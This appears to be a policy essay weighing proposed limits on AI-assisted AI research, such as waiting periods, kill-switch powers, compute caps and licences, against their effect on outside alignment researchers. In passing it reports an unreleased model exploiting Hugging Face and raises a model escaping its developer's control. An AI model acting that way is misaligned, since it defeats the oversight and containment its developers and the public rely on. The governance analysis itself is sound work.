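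Critics thought Anthropic's draft bill did too little. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Anthropic agreed to revise its draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company had left out its chief executive's proposals for slowing development. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the proposals were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to turn them into legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

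The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers models already in use. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the top AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The companies would have to build a way to do this. Lieu's office says they would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records, which would make it harder to hide a breach.

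Only the largest developers would have duties under this bill, but all their customers could lose a model at once, as happened with Fable 5 in June. The order might come just after a model had escaped its developer's control, when outside researchers would particularly want to examine it. The bill's sponsors don't mention keeping a copy available for them.

State laws could add to these federal ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If California exceeded that minimum, MATS fellows in Berkeley might have to follow rules that don't apply to fellows in London.

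### Anthropic's waiting period and release pause

When a government or a company holds back a release, the lab's own staff can usually keep using the model. Amodei has proposed a limit on internal use too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with employee-like access to the labs. The legislation would also include what Amodei calls a speed limit, to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without people.

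Amodei treats AI-assisted research as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, which they have done at Anthropic for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds another, without human intervention or understanding. To separate the two, Amodei wants a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", in the wording Lifland quotes.

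This is the closest any of these proposals comes to a workable definition of restricted AI-assisted research. It depends on what people use the model for, so an in-house team could use a new model for alignment research from the first day without an exemption. Outside researchers normally couldn't use the model during the waiting period anyway, because the lab wouldn't have released it. Evaluators inside the lab could check its records of internal use for breaches, but they would often have to judge why someone ran an experiment.

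Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use, as well as commercial releases, that pose an unacceptable risk. It could do so if a model had reached certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A single order could then apply to both lab staff and customers. Lifland supports the power but expects disputes about risk because nobody can yet measure it well.

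Anthropic has voluntarily begun a shorter waiting period. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The company describes this as an experiment. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if it stayed in force as AI took over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

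On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause affects outside researchers much more than the waiting period does. Suppose Anthropic finished training a new model on January 4, 2027. Its alignment staff could use the model that day, and its capabilities staff from January 18. A MATS fellow who started in January could still be using Fable 5.2 at the end of the programme in March or April.

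The pause is easy to justify, because a model that helps people write cyberattacks is more dangerous with millions of users than with a few thousand employees. On its own, the pause has limited effects except on people who study Claude, because OpenAI and Google can continue to release models. Anthropic has paused only general release, so it could still let selected outside researchers use the new model, as it let selected organisations use Mythos Preview.

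As a third measure, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Both outsiders and Anthropic's staff would get that model later than planned. The delay is hard to check from outside. In the LessWrong comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and turned to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another thought an employee would report a fake delay. The embedded evaluators may be able to settle such questions, but ordinary customers have to trust the company.

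### Three projects under the proposed definitions

The restrictions proposed for labs could end up applying to everyone, either because Congress writes them broadly or because suppliers pass their obligations on to customers. The table shows how each rule's definitions would likely apply to three projects in that case. In the first, a fellow's agent writes an interpretability library, which is a set of programs for examining what happens inside a model. In the second, a university team's agent improves a training method to make a model more honest. In the third, a nonprofit runs hundreds of agents that search for new alignment methods.

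| Project | Amodei's waiting period | MIRI's research restrictions | Khanna's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability library | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Training method for honesty | Unclear | Probably restricted | Depends on which model the agent trains |
| Hundreds of agents seeking alignment methods | Allowed, unless results count as well as purpose | Restricted in part | Depends on whether the agents improve themselves |

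The interpretability library is the easiest case. The fellow wants to understand a model rather than improve it, so the project falls outside Amodei's waiting period. A rule that covered the library because someone might later use it to design a better model would also cover most of computer science. MIRI wants its restrictions to be narrow, so they probably wouldn't cover the library either.

A rule based on how independently the agent works could lead to a different result. Whitesides and Harrigan want labs to report work that AI completes without human review. That criterion is sensible for monitoring but would be a poor basis for a ban. A fellow who can't program might not read most of the library's code, while an experienced engineer at a lab might review every line of a program that makes the next frontier model much more capable. The fellow's project would look more automated even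 though it would be far less dangerous.

The university team's project is harder to classify because honesty and capability overlap. A model that admits when it doesn't know something is more honest, and customers also find it more useful. If the team's method reduced false answers in general, a lab might well adopt it for its next model. This happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it became an important part of making chat assistants good enough to sell.

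Under Amodei's wording, the team would need to know whether "used to enhance" refers to the project's purpose or its result. A test based on purpose would protect the team, but it would also protect a company that calls all its training research honesty work. Under a test based on results, the team couldn't know whether the project was legal until it had finished. MIRI's restrictions would probably cover the project whatever its purpose or result, since new training methods for general models are among the main things Scher and colleagues want to stop. Keeping the experiment small might not exempt it, because a method that works on a small model could also work on a large one.

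Whether Khanna's ban applies could depend on which agent the team uses. If an agent built on Kimi K3.1 Pro trained a copy of Kimi, a model would literally be improving itself. If the team used Claude to train Kimi instead, the research and the result might be the same, but no model would be improving itself. The team could avoid the ban by switching agents, and so could a company with worse intentions. The words "on their own" might also protect a team that approved each change, depending on how much approval the agency required.

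The nonprofit has the clearest safety purpose, but its system of agents is also the most worrying. The agents would search for training methods that score well on honesty, much like the agents in Chen and colleagues' study. If the nonprofit replaced the honesty score with a mathematics score, the same system would search for ways to make models more capable. An inspector who saw only the agents' activity might struggle to tell which kind of research they were doing, and nobody at the nonprofit could review everything that hundreds of agents did.

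This project would also be easier to detect than the other two. A supplier would notice hundreds of agents running on one account, and a data centre's operator would notice the training jobs, whereas a fellow's library might exist only on a laptop. Under MIRI's agreement, the nonprofit could probably still search for ways to monitor or test existing models, but not for new ways to train them. Amodei's waiting period would restrict the project least. It applies only to new models, and if the 60 to 90 days began when a lab's staff first had the model, the wait could end before the nonprofit could rent it, as would have happened with Fable 5.

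## Whether restrictions would widen the gap

A strict rule could stop both a nonprofit and an alignment team at Anthropic from running hundreds of research agents. The nonprofit would fall further behind only if it had been getting more from its agents than Anthropic's team had, or if the rule restricted the nonprofit more in practice.

The argument that restrictions on AI-assisted research would widen the gap has four premises:

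1. Outside groups would lose much of their output without commercial assistants.
2. In-house teams would lose proportionally less.
3. No substitute or exemption would make up the difference.
4. Outside research has value that in-house work cannot replace.

If the fourth premise were false, a wider gap would matter mainly to the outside researchers themselves.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is true of a ban on all AI assistance, which would probably reduce an ordinary empirical group's output by 20 to 50 percent. It is much weaker if only commercial assistants become unavailable, because switching to Kimi K3.1 Pro would lower output on the ten-week project by about 16 percent. Goodfire's warning about unread code supports the premise, and Raschka's measurements of open-weight models are evidence against it.

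The second premise is more doubtful. Labs might keep their best models for themselves, and a rule that covered only released models would then not restrict in-house teams. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20 percent expected public release. One researcher predicted that a lab would keep its largest model and sell cheaper ones trained on that model's output.

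If a rule covered internal models too, the labs would also lose a lot. On one reading of the METR estimates that Lorica summarises, AI accounts for 80 percent of the pace Anthropic has added. If so, losing AI would slow the company from twice its earlier pace to 1.2 times, a drop of 40 percent, which is within the range for outside groups. The comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that labs gain less from AI than everyone else.

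Some supporters of restrictions want them to apply only to the AI companies. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, calls for immediate limits on the companies' use of recursive self-improvement. Brakel is director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. If such limits also slowed the companies' alignment teams, and outside groups kept their tools, the gap would narrow.

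Whether the third premise holds depends on how legislators write the rule. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers the key goal of restraining capabilities to be making room for alignment research on real AI systems, including automated research (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*). Governments that agreed would exempt this research. Other people are so pessimistic about alignment research, or so worried that it will make models more capable, that they would stop it too. Open-weight models could replace most of what outside groups lost, but only if the law let people use them.

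There is good evidence for the fourth premise, some of it recent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. For this review, METR needed Anthropic's private documents much more than a coding agent. A ban on assistants would therefore spare some of the outside work that is hardest to replace. It would do the most damage to experiments, many of which an in-house team could also run.

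### What different rules would do to the gap

Suppose an outside group and an in-house team of the same size take on the same project, and an assistant can speed up 60 percent of the work (*p* = 0.6). Public tools make that part three times as fast, and the lab's internal tools make it five times as fast. To isolate the effect of the tools, suppose also that the two teams would be equally productive without AI. Amdahl's law then gives these results:

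| Rule | Outside speed-up | In-house speed-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.67 | 1.92 | 1.15 |
| Nobody may use AI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only outside groups lose AI | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Outside groups keep only open-weight tools (*s* = 2) | 1.43 | 1.92 | 1.35 |

A ban on everyone narrows the gap between the in-house team and outside researchers, because the in-house team loses better tools. The wider gap in the third row could arise if a law exempted a few licensed labs, or if suppliers cut off their customers but kept using the same models themselves. Open-weight tools would prevent about three quarters of that increase.

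Outside groups may have more work for assistants to speed up, since they can't ask a lab's engineers for help. If *p* is 0.8 for the outside group and still 0.6 for the in-house team, the outside group's speed-up is 2.14, and the ratio of the in-house team's speed-up to the outside group's is 0.90. AI then helps the outside group more, even though the lab's tools are better, and banning AI for everyone would raise the ratio to 1.00. The two teams gain equally when the outside group's *p* is 0.72.

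More generally, if *G*₀ is the gap when nobody uses AI, the gap with AI is

*G* = *G*₀ × *U*(in-house) / *U*(outside),

where *U* is each team's overall speed-up. A ban that applies equally to both teams sets each *U* to 1 and returns the gap to *G*₀. It therefore widens the gap only if outside groups were gaining proportionally more from AI, or in other words if their reliance was higher.

Outside groups may well be gaining more from assistants at the moment. In the earlier example where colleagues did half of an in-house team's engineering, the gap was 1.32 with assistants and 1.43 without them, so banning them for both groups would widen it slightly. When the lab's model also halved the time for reading and design, the gap was 2.35, and the same ban would narrow it to 1.43. A ban that hurts outside groups' relative position in 2026 could therefore improve it a few years later, once the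 labs have models that do much of the reading and design.

### Equal rules and unequal enforcement

These calculations assume that both teams obey the rule equally. A supplier can see what outside researchers do with its models and block whatever the law forbids, but nobody can monitor and block the supplier's own use in the same way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

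Secrecy already makes it hard to tell whether labs are keeping their own promises. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model exploited Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Fortune (2026), several outside experts believed the incident might have crossed the threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. Lab staff may also face fewer technical barriers than customers. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say labs have often not deployed safeguards internally.

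A lab could also keep some of its AI-assisted work without breaking the law. Its lawyers could argue that a model that tidies up data is ordinary software, or ask the regulator for a ruling and carry on in the meantime. Suppose a ban covers all the assisted work in the example, the outside group complies fully, and the in-house team finds a way to keep using AI for a third of that work. Its speed-up is then

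1 / (0.8 + 0.2/5) = 1.19.

The gap is therefore 1.19, slightly wider than the 1.15 before the ban.

Paperwork has a similar effect, because much of it takes the same time for a small project as for a large one. If two fellows had to spend 100 hours on it, they would lose about 10 percent of their 960 working hours. An in-house team of two could leave most of it to the lab's compliance staff. Licences that required a year in business and certified employees, as Anthropic's Red Team Access does, would exclude the fellows altogether.

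The opposing case is that labs are much easier to inspect than several hundred scattered researchers. Labs are few and have large data centres, detailed records and thousands of employees who might report a breach. Some of the law is already in place. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

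Inspectors are unlikely to find a small open-weight model running on someone's desktop computer, but the outside researchers who could hide most easily are not typical. Universities and nonprofits have funders, lawyers and reputations, and they publish their methods, so most of them would obey the restrictions. Any that didn't would have trouble publishing the results.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of what inspection can currently achieve. A small team worked for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and saw a lot of private data, but didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, but a regulator enforcing a ban could hardly let the company decide what to publish about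 its own compliance.

Inspectors also have to know which computers to look at. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a lab could get around almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors effectively. Lifland wants labs to report regularly how they use all their computing power, and independent auditors to check those reports. If a government passed a general ban before such a system existed, the ban would mostly restrict people outside the labs.

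### Whether more time would make up for it

Many supporters of restrictions would probably accept a wider gap in exchange for slower progress. Amodei wants capabilities to improve more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Carlsmith argues that time matters even if AI systems end up doing most of the alignment research. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

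The simplest test of this reply is to multiply a group's speed by the time it has. Suppose dangerous models are two years away and the outside group from the table loses all its AI. Its speed falls from 1.67 to 1, so it would need three years and four months to do two years' work at its old speed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a lab's computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by about a year. If a ban on AI assistance caused the same delay, the group would have three years, but would get about 10 percent less done than in two years with commercial tools. If it could still use open-weight tools, it would get about 29 percent more done, even though the gap would have widened from 1.15 to 1.35.

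Extra years can't fully replace better tools. A fellowship still lasts twelve weeks, and a nonprofit has to pay salaries for any extra time. Some experiments also need a model capable enough to show the behaviour being studied, so three years with an older model may reveal less about it than one year with a newer one.

There is also a limit to how long a delay is worthwhile. Carlsmith compares how much each year of delay reduces the risk from misaligned AI with the risks people face in the meantime. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe. Safe superintelligence might remove both risks, so on this simple model another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks delay would easily achieve this for at least a few years. But the reduction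 depends on how much alignment research gets done each year, which is a reason to avoid restrictions that slow that research for no benefit.

Restricting outside groups would rarely gain any time. Two fellows who fine-tune a small model to flatter people have almost no effect on when a lab finishes its next model. The exception is when an outside group publishes a training method that a lab adopts, and MIRI wants to restrict that kind of research whoever does it. The need for more time is therefore a good reason to restrict the labs, but it rarely justifies taking coding agents away from anyone else.

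### Total safety research and the race with capabilities

A rule that narrows the gap can still be bad for safety. If one outside group and one in-house team each produced one unit of research without AI, the tools in the table would raise their combined output to 3.59. Banning AI for both would narrow the gap to 1.00 and cut combined output by 44 percent. Banning it for only the outside group would widen the gap to 1.92 but cut combined output by 19 percent. Someone who cared only about the amount of safety research, and thought the two teams' work equally useful, would prefer the second ban.

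Restrictions could also change the balance between safety and capabilities. Suppose capability researchers at the lab use the same tools as its alignment team, so a ban on everyone would slow them by 48 percent. Alignment research would slow by 44 percent, so the amount of it completed for each step in capabilities would rise by only about 7 percent. If the ban applied only to capability research, that amount would rise by 92 percent. An equal ban might do better than this suggests, because progress in capabilities is easier to score, so AI may speed it up more. Even so, most of the benefit comes from treating the two kinds of research differently.

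Extra safety work and slower competition also have different effects in economic models of the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent when labs race. Making every lab spend 25 percent of its computing on safety lowers the risk to 53.6 percent, whereas coordination between the labs lowers it to 4.1 percent. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but the difference between them suggests that restrictions do the most good when they slow all the labs together. The audits in the White House accord can increase safety work, but they leave each lab with as much to gain from going faster.

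Whether restrictions widen the gap also depends on where the computing power for extra safety research comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In one case, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent if development proceeds at full speed, and taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, reduces it to 51 percent. The best rule tested that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better, although every rule was subject to a limit on how long capabilities could be delayed. Outside researchers are customers, so a regulator who followed this approach could increase safety research inside the labs while giving everyone else less access to models.

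Larsen and Dean would take the computing power from capability research instead. In their example, its share of a lab's computing falls from 64 to 19 percent. The share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for research that does little for capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent. These last two shares both grow about 2.7 times, so in-house safety teams and customers would benefit to a similar extent. Larsen and Dean don't propose reserving any of the customers' share for research, and most of it would presumably go to businesses. But a lab would find it harder to justify tight usage limits by citing a shortage of computing power.

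### A safety exemption

A safety exemption would let alignment research continue under a rule that stopped other AI-assisted research, but a company could relabel capability research as safety research. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warned that companies had no detailed, publicly auditable plans for using automated researchers, and would have extremely strong incentives to use them for capability research. The paper recommended that safety teams in a centralised project list the research agendas and experiments they want automated researchers to work on. If companies had to publish such lists, inspectors could at least compare them with what the automated researchers were doing.

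Most proposals for a cap on capability research deal with relabelling by defining capabilities broadly. Larsen and Dean count any research that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than let real capability research through. If their definition proved too hard to apply, one option they suggest is to drop the exception for narrow safety work.

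That caution is sensible for labs, because a cap still lets them do some of the work it covers. An in-house team could train a model to be more honest within the lab's 15 or 20 percent. A university team with the same project would have to stop under an outright ban. A broad definition written for a cap could therefore do much more harm to outside groups if legislators copied it into a ban.

A size threshold would protect small groups better than a test of purpose. Westover and Sheffield consider work that uses little computing to be negligible, regardless of how a rule classifies it. A law could exempt every project below a certain amount of computing, measured in rented processors and in tokens. The fellows in the flattery project would then not have to fill in forms or explain their motives.

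A lab might try to exploit the threshold by paying fifty small nonprofits to do parts of one large project. On the website for the cap proposal, Dean and Larsen list computing outside the company among the evasions that worry them most. Regulators could respond by adding together projects that share a funder or send their results to the same lab. MATS and other fellowship programmes would then have to spend some time showing that their fellows' projects are separate. The nonprofit with hundreds of agents would probably be above any sensible threshold, and it should be, because its work is so hard to tell apart from capability research.

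### Licences for research projects

For projects above the threshold, a public body could license named researchers to use a specified model for a stated purpose. Suppliers would have to honour the licence, and inspectors could compare the project's records with its licence application. The licence could also act as a safe harbour if the suppliers agreed.

Licences could become a formality for well-connected applicants. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects something similar from rules that let companies deploy a model once they have argued convincingly that it is safe. Nobody knows how to make such an argument for a dangerously capable model, so Westover thinks companies would continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". A single experiment is easier to judge than a frontier model because it has a plan and a definite end,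 but the best-qualified reviewers would mostly have worked at the labs or hope to work there.

Licensing could also concentrate power. Carlsmith worries that international restraint will centralise AI development, especially if it leaves room for safety research and approving new systems, because someone has to decide who may go ahead. A board that licensed only a few trusted institutions would give them a large advantage over other outside groups and the public.

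For small groups, the main problem is the wait. A two-week review would take up a sixth of a twelve-week fellowship, and a three-month review would outlast it. Licensing a whole programme for a few years would avoid this delay, and fellows could then start new projects by notifying the board. Independent researchers would still have to find a programme or university willing to take responsibility for them.

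### Equal access to the labs' models

Brinton's simpler proposal, in *If it's not safe for the public*, is to let labs use only publicly released models for their own research and development. In the example, the in-house team would then work three times as fast as by hand, like everyone else, and the gap due to tools would disappear. Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index from late February to late September 2026, or 5.4 points if the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable are included.

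A lab could satisfy the rule by releasing its best model at a price nobody would pay, or with filters that block research. It could also be tempted to release a dangerous model early so that its own staff could use it. The rule would need to define what counts as a genuine release, and the government would need the power to stop an unsafe one.

A required delay before models may do AI research avoids that incentive, but its effect on outsiders depends on whom it covers. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (LessWrong users elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a delay on internal use alone from one that also covers external use. Anthropic's staff had a model of Mythos's class 15 weeks before the public did. If a six-month delay had applied only to internal use, outside researchers could have used such a model for AI research about 11 weeks before Anthropic's staff could.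 If the delay had also covered external use, both groups would have waited the full six months.

A narrower version would give vetted outside alignment researchers a new model on the same day as in-house alignment staff. This seems the best option while a model is too dangerous for general release, and Anthropic's arrangements for Mythos Preview show that it is practical. As with a safe harbour, the lab should not choose the researchers. Small groups would have to meet security requirements, perhaps by working in an approved office, which would be hard for people who live far from one.

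### Public funding

Governments could also leave the rules unchanged and compensate outside groups for what they lose. If a group's speed-up fell from 1.67 to 1.43 because it had to use open-weight tools, it would need a sixth more staff to produce as much as before. If it lost AI altogether, it would need two thirds more. For a programme the size of the UK's Alignment Project, with £27 million of grants, the first case would cost about £4.5 million, which is less than OpenAI contributed to that programme, and the second about £18 million, if output grows in line with spending.

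Grants would attract applicants who describe whatever they already do as alignment research, and would favour institutions with staff who write applications. Small groups would spend time applying and might wait months for payment. They could start using a publicly hosted open-weight model sooner, since they would need only an account. The host would have to check who its users were, and a few heavy users could take most of the capacity unless it set limits. If the law banned AI assistance altogether, hosting a model would not be an option, and governments would have to find and train enough people to do the work by hand.
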